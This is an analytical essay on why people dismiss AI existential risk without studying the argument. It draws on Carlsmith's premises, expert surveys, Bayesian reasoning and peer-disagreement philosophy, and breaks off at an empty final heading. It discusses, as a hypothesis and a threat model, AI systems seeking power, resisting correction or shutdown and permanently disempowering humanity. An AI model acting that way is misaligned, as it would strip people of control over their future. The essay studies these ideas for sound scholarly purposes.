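# Why people may dismiss AI existential risk without studying the argument, and how incentives affect whether they look

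## What is the claim, and what counts as engaging with the argument?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. AI experts disagree enormously about how large that risk is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who puts it at effectively zero. Part of the explanation may be that many people who reject the case for the risk have never examined it, because nothing gave them a reason to.

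In *Facing ai extinction*, an essay for New Scientist in April 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for extinction risk, and that the main reasons for their lack of worry are cultural and historical. By 2012, several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most of the field was working on specific tasks such as autonomous driving and had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the worry again, researchers were quick to dismiss them as ignorant. Krueger draws on ten years in the field but doesn't count how many researchers fit his description.

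PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, extends the claim to nearly everyone in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It says most people first react with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and often feel fear only after long thought. The group assumes the danger is real and then asks why people fail to see it, so its list of psychological obstacles cannot help readers decide whether the doubters are wrong.

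*Motivation gaps*, an essay by a self-described critic of the idea of AI existential risk, points out that people who think the risk is high have an obvious reason to spread the word. People who think it is low read an article or two, find them unconvincing and move on, much as few atheists go from door to door. Public criticism of the idea will therefore tend to be lazy or hostile whether or not the idea is right.

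### The argument itself

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the AI risk argument in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the horizon. Without the date, four plainer premises carry most of the content:

1. People will become able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that confers power, such as science, business or military strategy, and that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They will have strong incentives to build them.
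2. Building such systems so that they reliably pursue what their makers intend will be much harder than building systems that fall short of this and still look attractive to deploy.
3. Some of the systems that fall short will seek power over people and resist correction, because power helps with a very wide range of goals.
4. This will go so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

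The third premise is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find some of the same means useful, including power.

Other versions divide the argument differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses three premises and presents them as plausible but not certain. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the reasoning of speakers on both sides into short chains. In 14 chains, from 12 speakers, an AI with goals at odds with human welfare displaces humanity. In another six, from four speakers, the gap in intelligence alone is the danger, because people cannot control or negotiate with something far more capable than they are. Someone who has met only the version about intelligence has not heard why an AI's goals might go wrong, which is a large part of Carlsmith's argument.

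### Four statements in one

The claim that "people dismiss AI risk because they have no incentive to look into it" combines four statements, some of which can be true while others are false.

1. Many people who reject the conclusion have not studied the argument.
2. They lack a motive to study it.
3. Their rejection is therefore weak evidence against the argument.
4. The incentives people start with decide whether they look.

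Counting could show whether many people have skipped the argument, though the answer may differ between groups. Krueger was writing about AI researchers, and PauseAI about the public. It is harder to establish whether these people lack a motive to study the argument. A person may skip it for lack of time, because nobody mentioned it to them, or because they have a motive to avoid it.

The statement about evidence concerns what an onlooker can infer from someone's verdict on an argument. The verdict is informative to the extent that a better or worse argument would have changed it. Someone who laughs after hearing only that AI might kill everyone would probably have laughed however good the premises were. This holds whether the person didn't look out of laziness or fear, so the inference depends only on the lack of study and can hold even if the explanation of motives is wrong. The inference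 has limits, because someone who has never read a paper on AI risk may still know a lot about how machine learning systems work, or may reason from the long record of failed prophecies of doom, a record PauseAI itself concedes. A weak objection also doesn't count in the argument's favour, and alarm without study should be discounted as much as dismissal without study.

The claim that incentives decide who looks at the argument is causal, so testing it requires comparing people whose incentives differ. *Motivation gaps* suggests a complication. If believing that the risk is high motivates people to keep reading, the best-read group will include many who were inclined to worry from the start. This would be a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joins them rather than by what happens to them there.

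### Degrees of engagement

Some people have never heard of the argument, and others have heard only its conclusion. Krueger's essay opens with a White House press conference where a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter. Someone watching that exchange would have heard the conclusion but none of the premises.

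People who are further along can restate the premises but have not tested them. Krueger puts his younger self roughly in this group. He knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. The people furthest along have also weighed the main objections and the replies to them. Engagement, in the sense that matters for the claim, requires both restating the argument fairly and weighing those objections and replies. Rejecting the conclusion without doing both is unstudied dismissal, while rejecting it or giving it a low probability after doing both is informed disagreement.

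David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is a clear case of informed disagreement. He restates Carlsmith's six premises, then disputes the support for instrumental convergence. He argues that power could help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it, because agents have several goals at once. He would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank. He also argues that an agent could pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the criticism in his earlier work as primarily negative, meaning that Thorstad finds the support for the premise inadequate but does not offer a full case that the premise is false.

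One way to do the weighing in the open is to put a credence, a personal probability, on each step. Carlsmith did so and arrived at about 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, a figure he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the question differently and asks readers for four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
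- B: given A, someone will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and at least one of B and C, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

All four assume no relevant change in regulation. The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

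where the middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true, treating them as independent. Take 50% for A, 20% for B, 50% for C and 90% for D, purely as an illustration, and the result is 3%. Raise D to 99% and it drops to 0.3%. Two people can agree on everything except how well human defences will hold, end up a factor of ten apart, and know exactly where they part company. (Bengio's product is not comparable with Carlsmith's figure. B is deliberate misuse, which the four premises above leave out, and Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic too.)

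Surveys can measure engagement only crudely. Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with terms such as "instrumental convergence", on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Such a scale tracks exposure to the literature more closely than engagement with the argument, because a person can understand that power helps with most goals without having heard the term, and can know the term without having considered an objection like Thorstad's.

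People's jobs and activism do not show how much of the argument they have worked through. PauseAI lists understanding, believing and acting as distinct difficulties, and quotes Bengio, who took a long time to act on the warnings, as saying that he had not wanted to think too much about it. Conversely, someone can join a protest against AI without being able to restate a single premise of the argument.

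### Passing for the other side

A better check is whether a person can state the other side's case in a way its holders accept. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this on the blog Econlib (2011). In his ideological Turing test, named after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human, a person tries to pass for a holder of a view they reject while judges try to spot the impostor. Caplan also thought a position is more likely to be correct if being able to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement, and less likely if people can explain it correctly and still disagree.

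In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into a measurement. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism, and asked each for three reasons that a supporter of either side might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing which side the writers were on. A reason written for the opposing side passed if people who held that view agreed with it about as much as they did, on average, with reasons from their own side. Roughly 54% passed on vaccination, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. On this test, people who said they often researched the topic did no better than people who said they rarely did, and the same was true of discussing it with opponents. Asking people whether they have looked into AI risk may therefore reveal little about whether they can restate the argument.

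The test can also be too easy. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party, half of them lying about which one. The 746 readers who tried to identify the fakes did no better than chance. One proposed explanation is that everybody hears about both parties all the time. Few people hear the premises of the AI risk argument that often, so faking might be harder there, but someone who had only picked up the vocabulary could still pass with a hundred words. A short statement also shows only whether someone can restate the argument, not whether they have weighed it. A stricter test would let the judges ask questions, such as what the best objection to the premise about power is and how a believer would answer it. Believers should have to take the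 same test, with Thorstad or someone like him among the judges.

### Inattention, information avoidance and motivated reasoning

People may fail such a test for quite different reasons. One is inattention, which means leaving something unexamined because attention is scarce, without wanting a particular answer. For example, a woman is waiting for blood results that will come by letter. When the letter arrives, she is busy with a sick child and a deadline, mistakes it for routine paperwork from the clinic, and leaves it on a pile, though she would open it on a quiet evening.

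Suppose instead that she knows what the envelope holds, has the evening free, and leaves it sealed because she dreads the result. This is information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something that would take little or no money or effort to learn. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) sets two conditions for the active kind: the person knows that the information is available, and would avoid it even if it were free. Leaving something unread to save attention does not qualify, because reading always takes time from something else. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing whether people will give up money to avoid the information. In one experiment the paper reviews, 16% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they carried the type of herpes virus that most participants considered more serious.

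Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell reluctance to know from scarce attention. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* lists not opening a letter as an example of avoidance, but warns that avoidance through inaction is hard to identify without knowing the person's motives. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies and six further datasets and found that nearly one person in three avoided medical information or was likely to. Feeling overloaded with information was among the stronger predictors, which suggests that scarce attention and reluctance to know often occur in the same person.

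If she opens the letter and finds bad news, she remembers that laboratories mix up samples, looks up the rate of false positives and asks for a second test. Had the news been good, she would have filed the letter without checking. This is motivated reasoning, weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. Her doubts may be sensible, and the laboratory may have made a mistake, but she is biased because she would raise those doubts only against bad news. Golman and colleagues class biased interpretation as another way of avoiding information. For the AI risk argument, it helps to distinguish motivated reasoning from not looking, because motivated reasoning can affect people who have read everything.

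Carlsmith's report can replace the letter in this example. An engineer who is busy shipping a product never gets round to reading it. Her colleague avoids it because he suspects it would make his life's work look bad. Their manager reads every page, but demands proof of each premise and accepts the first rebuttal available. The statement that people lack a motive to look describes only the engineer. Her colleague has a motive to avoid the report, so a free afternoon might lead her to read it but would not change his mind, although an observer would see the same unread report on both desks. Someone who works for an AI safety organisation could respond to Thorstad's paper in any of these three ways.

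## How many people have studied the argument?

No large survey has measured how many people have engaged with the AI risk argument in the full sense set out above. Researchers have instead asked AI experts whether they know certain terms and how much they have thought about the subject. Pollsters have asked the public how much they know or have heard about AI. The answers suggest that only a minority of AI experts have studied the argument in any depth, but it is much less clear that the others dismiss it.

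### Knowing the vocabulary

Field came closest to measuring what experts have read. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded, giving him a sample of 111 experts. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work.

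The experts rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", which the argument's third premise depends on. About this term, 63% of the experts knew nothing or knew only the name, 16% knew a little, and 21% knew a fair amount or more. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" the term, but this is an understatement, because the 16% who knew a little had also heard of it, as had some of the 63%.

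The results for the other safety terms varied widely. A third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. That share rose to 58% for scalable oversight, keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people, and to 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. An estimate of how many experts "know the literature" could therefore fall almost anywhere between 8% and 67%, depending on the term and the cut-off.

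Some experts may also understand these ideas without knowing their names. In the same survey, 43% of the experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples. Many people who train models do this every day without using the name. The same may be true of instrumental convergence. 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 63% hardly knew the term, so at least roughly one expert in seven accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing its name.

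The error could also be in the other direction, because Field relied on people's own ratings and did not ask anyone to define a term. Brand and colleagues found that similar self-reports poorly predicted who could state the other side's reasons.

Experts who knew "instrumental convergence" better were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23. Squaring it gives 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field nevertheless writes in his conclusion that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern.

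Even this weak correlation may owe a lot to a handful of people. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the safety researchers stood far apart from everyone else. These are the group means for four of the statements, where AGI means AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics:

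| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All of the safety researchers' means are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. They know the vocabulary because it is their job, and many of them presumably chose the job because they were worried. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale. A rough calculation then gives a correlation of about −0.16 from that gap alone, even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among all the other experts. (The industry means appear to come from 14 people,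 too few to show much about how incentives differ between industry and academia.)

Academics' average answer on whether the risks are overstated was close to the midpoint of 3, and they mostly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, which doesn't look like dismissal. Across all groups, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can be concerned about it and still think that people who put it at 50% are overstating it.

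Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but his data can't distinguish between the two. Among experts who knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the other experts. The people in the 29% may have had informed disagreements, but there were only about seven of them, and nobody asked them for their reasons.

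Field also tried giving people something to read. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages, which took less than five minutes:

- An excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises the worry about AI systems with the wrong goals.
- An excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of technology, which is mostly about technologies other than AI.
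- An excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future.
- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

The experts rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the passages about AI risk did not have clearly different effects from the WIRED article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that the experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. But only 87 people got past the reading task, or about 22 per passage, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment also can't show whether serious study changes minds, because the experts spent only five minutes with an excerpt.

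### Having thought about the subject

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a much larger group a vaguer question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025). They surveyed 738 AI researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. For the second survey, they invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% said the same about when such machines might arrive.

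The 10.3% understates the share who had thought seriously about the subject. *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics of the survey, lists the five possible answers with the example given for each. "A great deal" meant that the topic had been a particular interest, and "a lot" meant having thought enough to have one's own views. "A moderate amount" meant reading something about it now and again, "a little" meant that it had come up in conversation a few times, and "very little" meant not being able to remember thinking about it. 1,113 people, about 40% of the sample, chose one of the top two answers, and 621, about 22%, chose one of the bottom two.

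So about one researcher in ten took a particular interest in "social impacts", and about four in ten had thought about them enough to have their own view. Neither figure measures how many had studied the AI risk argument, because "social impacts" also covers unemployment and inequality. Someone could think about those for years without considering whether an AI would resist correction.

Researchers who had thought more about the subject considered extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, more likely, but the paper's figures for how much more likely are inconsistent. In one appendix table, 71% of those who had given the subject a lot or a great deal of thought put the chance of such an outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had given it little or very little. The next table gives both groups a median of 5%. These figures can't all be right, because if 71% of a group answer above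 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

The figures for extremely good outcomes contradict each other in the same way. Only 41% of those who had thought more reportedly put the chance of such an outcome above 10%, yet their median was 15%. Both contradictions disappear if somebody accidentally swapped the 71% and the 41%. In that case, 41% of the researchers who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less, a gap of seven percentage points instead of 37. These figures would also fit the whole sample, in which 38% put the chance at 10% or more.

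The median answer to separate questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought more about the subject and 5% among those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues warn that this difference could be a selection effect, since people may think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned.

When surveyed, AI researchers who had hardly thought about the subject typically put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5%. This counts against the claim that people dismiss the risk because they haven't studied it, since someone who gives a 5% chance hasn't dismissed it. However, the researchers gave this answer when prompted for a number, so it may not show how they treat the risk otherwise.

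It is unclear how reliable such a number is. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her result. She argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her reply works for people who have a definite belief and struggle to express it, but someone who can't remember ever thinking about the question may not have one.

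Other answers in the same survey suggest where researchers' doubts may lie. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each one. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. This trait is close to the third premise of the argument set out above, which Thorstad attacks. Researchers also read a short summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. A majority, 54%, called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Many researchers therefore took at least part of the argument seriously after reading it, although most did not think the problem more valuable to work on than others in AI.

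### Who answers, and what the questions assume

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 researchers on the mailing list, but he declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before answering.

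The objection about the assumption is weaker than it seems. It applies to the question about extremely good and bad outcomes, which every respondent received. The three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment did not include the assumption, and their medians in 2023 were 5%, 10% and 5%. Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, makes a related complaint that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. A respondent could therefore give a probability for the conclusion of the AI risk argument without considering any of its premises. This is equally a problem for people who cite the survey as evidence that the risk is real and for people who cite the low answers as informed disagreement.

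Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility of a selection effect. If many sceptics did the same, the people who stayed would be more worried than the field as a whole. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by offering $50 for taking part and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. They then ran several checks:

- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few can have left when they reached the questions about extinction.
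- The team looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry, women and highly cited researchers were less likely to take part. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group. Seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.
- When Grace left out everyone who had given the subject even a moderate amount of thought, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

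The last check is the most useful because it rules out the possibility that a group of people strongly worried about AI produced the 5%. It can't rule out that many sceptics stayed away, since nobody knows what the 85% who did not take part believe. For the 2024 survey, Grace gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

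### The main worry and the probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a study from University College London, seems at first to contradict all this. The team surveyed 4,260 people who had written AI papers, in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Existential risk came to 3.4%, less than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

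The team counted existential risk separately from worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), though each of these overlaps with existential risk as other researchers use the term. Together the four categories cover at most about 10% of answers, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Roughly 3% to 10% of these researchers therefore named something like existential risk as their main worry.

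This is compatible with a median probability of 5%, because the two surveys measure different things. Suppose a researcher is almost sure that AI will flood the internet with false information, thinks many people will probably lose their jobs, and gives human extinction a 5% chance. If she can name only one worry, she may well choose misinformation, which she can already see happening. Her choice wouldn't show how likely she thinks extinction is. A colleague who gives extinction a 1% chance might name extinction because it would be so much worse than his other worries.

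Grace and colleagues asked respondents about 11 possible scenarios. The most common concern was the spread of false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the same survey, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special insight into the future. They also read too much into their own 3.4% figure, taking it as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but the great majority of them named something else.

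Neither team measured how many researchers had studied the argument, but both found researchers who thought other people misunderstood AI. In the University College London survey, 5.4% named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their main worry and 5.1% named hype. Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many AI researchers thus attribute other people's alarm to ignorance, which is also how Krueger explains researchers' lack of alarm. Both explanations could be right, because someone can know how current systems work without knowing the case for existential risk, and vice versa.

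The University College London sample is larger but probably less representative. The researchers sent 99,516 invitations and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. If we count only the responses they analysed, as Grace does, the rate was about 4%.

### What the public has heard

Public polls mostly measure how much people know or have heard about AI in general. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 45% of American adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The figures had barely changed since April 2025, when 47% gave one of the top two answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. A student who uses a chatbot for homework could truthfully answer "a great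 deal" to either question without having heard that anyone worries about AI causing human extinction.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026 came closer to the subject. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had kept up with reports of leading AI companies asking for slower development and more oversight. That is high for a question about a specific piece of news, but people who followed it may know that the companies are worried without knowing why.

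The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked public awareness of AI existential risk since its founding. It reports that awareness has recently been growing faster than in the previous two years, though it cautions that it has few data points. It has also found that people who are aware of the risk often support far-reaching measures, such as a government-mandated pause, as do some who are unaware of it. Support for a pause therefore doesn't reliably show that someone has heard the argument.

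Worry is much more widespread than these measures of knowledge would suggest. In late September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI may threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March, 53% felt they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. If that share did not change much over the summer, at least a quarter of adults were concerned about human survival while feeling that they knew little about AI. These numbers do not fit well with PauseAI's account, in which most people first respond with ridicule and disbelief. In late 2026, more Americans may have been concerned about the threat without studying the argument than had dismissed it without studying the argument, although people can be concerned about a threat without believing that it is likely.

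People's own estimates of their knowledge can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has called for a pause on giant AI experiments, tested Americans' knowledge of AI and asked them to rate their own knowledge. People with high test scores tended to accept the risks more and to want heavier regulation. People who used AI often, worked in the technology industry or called themselves advanced or expert had views much like those of low scorers, and were more open to a role for technology companies.

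In Field's survey, by contrast, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI safety terms were more worried. The results may differ because the surveys measured different kinds of knowledge. People learn AI safety terms mainly from those who write about the risk, whereas the Future of Life Institute asked about AI technology, which people can learn about by using it or working in the industry. Field's most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar than the others with machine learning concepts, which fits this explanation.

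## How does dismissal without study differ from disagreement after it?

Many people who worry about AI, and many who don't, have never studied the AI risk argument. To see how much their opinions should count, suppose an onlooker gives a credence of 50% to the claim that the argument fails. A friend who has never looked into it says that she isn't worried. The onlooker needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would say this if the argument fails, divided by the probability that she would say it if the argument holds. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

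new odds that it fails = old odds × P(statement, if it fails) / P(statement, if it holds)

If she would say "not worried" 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 90/90, or 1. The odds stay at 1 to 1, so her statement is no evidence. A thousand friends like her would add no evidence either, because each would multiply the odds by 1.

Suppose people who study the argument reject it 70% of the time when it fails and 30% of the time when it holds. If an onlooker starts out 50% confident that the argument fails, then learns that a colleague has studied and rejected it, the odds that it fails become 7 to 3, and the onlooker's confidence rises to 70%. If the colleague had accepted the argument, that confidence would have fallen to 30%. A second rejection, by someone who reached it independently, would raise the 70% to about 84%.

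These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often people who study the argument judge it correctly. The argument's conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails, because AI could be dangerous for reasons it leaves out, such as deliberate misuse.

Alarm without study is also weak evidence. Suppose a man has seen a few films about killer robots and would say he was worried 80% of the time whether or not the argument is sound. The likelihood ratio is 80/80, or 1, so his alarm is no evidence that the argument is sound. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival, but the answers of those who had never encountered the argument's premises are very little reason to accept those premises.

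Few real people have a ratio of exactly 1. An engineer who trains models every day might notice something that bears on the argument without having read it. Suppose engineers like her say "not worried" 90% of the time if the argument fails and 85% if it holds. One such statement raises the onlooker's confidence that the argument fails from 50% to 51%. Forty would raise it to 91% if the engineers had made up their minds independently, but they probably haven't. If Krueger is right that AI researchers' lack of worry is largely cultural, the forty engineers may be repeating the same opinion.

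The ratio also depends on who chooses to study. If most people who study AI risk are already inclined to worry, they might reject the argument only 40% of the time when it fails and 10% of the time when it holds. A rejection from one of them would raise the onlooker's credence that the argument fails from 50% to 80%, while an acceptance would lower it only to 40%.

### When both people have studied it

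It is harder to know what to do after studying the argument carefully and meeting someone equally capable who has reached the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

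Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that peers who disagree should usually move their beliefs towards each other's. In one of his examples, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have disagreed before, and each has been right equally often. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He says much the same about two weather forecasters with equally good records and the same data, one of whom gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%.

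Christensen objects to simply saying that both forecasters are being reasonable, an attitude that the philosopher Adam Elga called "live-and-let-live". In Christensen's example, two doctors disagree about a gravely ill patient. One gives theory A a 65% chance of being right and the other gives it 35%, and the treatment that theory A calls for is excruciating. The first doctor can hardly order that treatment while admitting that her colleague's figure has just as much support as her own.

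Elga went on to defend the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. Kelly argues instead that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence may keep their view, because a peer's disagreement alone need not make it unreasonable. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that splitting the difference would let two people make badly reasoned opinions reasonable just by averaging them. He holds that the original evidence still counts alongside the disagreement.

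For AI risk, it isn't obvious how to split the difference. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and her peer puts it at 0.1%. The average of the two probabilities is about 5%. If they average on a scale where each tenfold change in the odds counts as one step, they get about 1%. Both methods give each person equal weight.

Kelly and Christensen agree about many cases in which people don't share the evidence. If Christensen remembers eating bacon and eggs and a friend guesses that he had cereal, he has no reason to change his mind. Kelly says he could discount disagreement from people who lack evidence he has, but only if seeing that evidence would change their views. Believers in AI risk often skip this condition. Showing that a critic hasn't read Carlsmith isn't enough to discount the critic's view, because the critic might read him and still disagree, as some superforecasters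 did after long study.

Someone who knows less should generally move their view towards the views of those who know more. Kelly argues for this on the grounds that a person who can't see the evidence can treat the beliefs of someone who has seen it as a sign of what it supports. A person who has only heard that AI might kill everyone should therefore give weight to the views of people who have worked through the argument's premises. These people disagree widely, so deferring to them as a group would not justify certainty in either direction.

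Often each side knows something the other doesn't. An engineer may know a great deal about how models behave in training but never have heard of instrumental convergence, which a philosopher who has never trained a model may understand in detail. They would do better to share what they know before comparing probabilities. Even then, they may not accept each other as peers. Elga pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each already doubts the other's judgement on the subject. The same could easily happen to two people who disagree about how AI systems learn, how fast they will improve and how well institutions cope.

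### Andrew Ng's inquiry

In June 2023, soon after prominent AI scientists signed a statement on extinction risk, Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, respected some of the signatories, including Bengio, and felt an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood the risk. He promised to talk to people who might explain it and to report back.

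In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that October, Ng reported that the people he had sought out worried someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might inadvertently wipe out humanity, as humans have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He compared disproving them to proving that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

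Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, told a US Senate forum that he had spoken with many of the leading voices on catastrophic risk and still saw no plausible path to extinction. He also offered an illustrative estimate for the next 100 years:

- The chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity is less than 0.1%.
- The chance that other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it is less than 1%.
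- The chance that it gains the ability to wipe out humanity is less than 1%.

Multiplying the three figures gives one in 10 million. Ng says that the calculation is hypothetical and that some of its assumptions are debatable.

If each figure were 10%, the result would be one in 1,000, or 10,000 times higher. The second figure looks especially unreliable, because companies that train their systems in similar ways might give several of them the same flaw, including those meant to raise the alarm. Ng also estimates only the chance of extinction, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that humanity permanently lose power, so an AI would not have to make Earth uninhabitable.

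Ng did much more than dismiss the idea unheard, but he probably doesn't meet the strict standard of engagement. Carlsmith would not accept "It could happen" as a summary of his argument, and Ng doesn't discuss why an AI with a harmless goal might seek power to achieve it. The people he consulted may have explained this badly. Keeping his original view doesn't show that he was closed-minded, since an open-minded person would do the same if the argument were bad.

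### What a motive can and cannot show

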